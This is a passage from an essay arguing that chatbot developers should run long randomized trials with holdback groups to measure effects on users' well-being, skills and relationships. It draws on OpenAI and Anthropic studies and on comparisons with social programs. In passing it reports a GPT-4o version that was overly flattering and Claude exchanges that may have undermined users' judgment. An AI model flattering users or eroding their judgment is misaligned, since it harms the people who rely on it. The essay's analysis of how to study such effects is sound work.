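OpenAI helped run the four-week trial of 981 people, which had no holdback group. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents the trial alongside an analysis of nearly 40 million interactions.

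Anthropic published a longer study in December 2026. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). Time spent using Claude was almost unrelated to well-being. Users' average rating of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and fell three times as much among those aged 18 to 24.

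Anthropic said the study could not show what caused these changes. The study had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude, and Diario TI's *Anthropic* notes that people who had cut down their use were more likely to drop out of the study. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* says that many young people start university or a job in September, which might explain why they felt less capable. Anthropic is planning a study of young people that includes non-users. That will help, but users and non-users will still differ in other ways unless the company assigns use at random.

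In October 2026, OpenAI released figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager paused or stopped within five minutes. Many might have done so without the reminder. OpenAI could test this by not showing it to a few randomly chosen teenagers and comparing how often they pause or stop.

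Outside researchers have gained some access to companies' data. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, each analyse about 250,000 conversations. Conversations can suggest which harms to look for. When Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations, it found that users tended to view exchanges favourably even when Claude might have been undermining their judgment. But researchers can't tell from a conversation what the user did next.

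In 2025, the physician Eric Topol called for large, rigorous trials "of longer duration", according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published one that tracked how a general chatbot affected its users' health or relationships over a year. Regulators do not seem to require such a trial before a company releases one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the GPT-4o update to identify areas that may need more oversight, but the brief has no legal force.

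A developer that runs a trial should register it and publish the results, and could make them more credible by letting outsiders analyse the data.

### Whether a chatbot is like a social program

People who build chatbots could fairly object that their product is very different from a boot camp. They test changes constantly and can withdraw a bad one within days, while California kept its prison visits after a trial with poor results. They also don't force anyone to use their product.

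The speed helps with faults that users notice. But the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model until August. A user who gradually sees less of her friends may never think to complain about the chatbot.

The constant experiments don't solve this problem, because they mostly track ratings and use, which the company records automatically. Friendships and careers change slowly, and the company has no record of them. Someone who stops using the chatbot because it made her life worse also disappears from the logs, much as staff lose sight of youths who quit a program. But companies can assign people at random without persuading dozens of agencies to follow the lottery, which was Finckenauer's hardest problem.

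People's free choice to use a product is weak evidence that it is good for them. Fortune (2026) describes users who begged Altman not to retire GPT-4o, but the Cambridge-Somerville men valued their counsellors too. Free choice does matter morally, since a county that locks up a boy has more to justify than a company whose adult customers can leave. But a pupil whose school adopts an AI tutor has less choice than an adult at home.

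The comparison with social programs is therefore fairly weak for visible faults and strong for slow effects on health, skills and relationships.

### Models that change during the trial

A year-long trial may test a model that nobody uses any more by the time the trial ends. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year. If a harm comes from a quirk of one version, a quick test of that version's replies will be more useful than a long trial.

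But evaluators can randomize something that outlasts any one version of the model. In the memory trial, the company could update the model for both groups at the same time while withholding memory from one. The trial would then measure the effect of memory across several models, which is what users would experience. Zhao and colleagues' trial is similar in this respect, because they blocked AI assistants in general, not a particular model.

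A company could also start a new holdback group every three months. If the memory did more harm to people who joined after a certain update, the company would know which change to examine. However, each group would have to be large enough to produce a clear result on its own.

A company could also use one long trial to find an early sign of later harm. Suppose people with the new memory spent less time with friends in the first month and were lonelier after a year. The company could then test each new version for a month and measure time with friends. This shortcut can fail because a program may improve the early sign but worsen the final outcome. The San Quentin prison visits, for example, seemed to improve attitudes but increase arrests. The company would therefore need to repeat the long trial from time to time to check that less time with friends still predicted loneliness.
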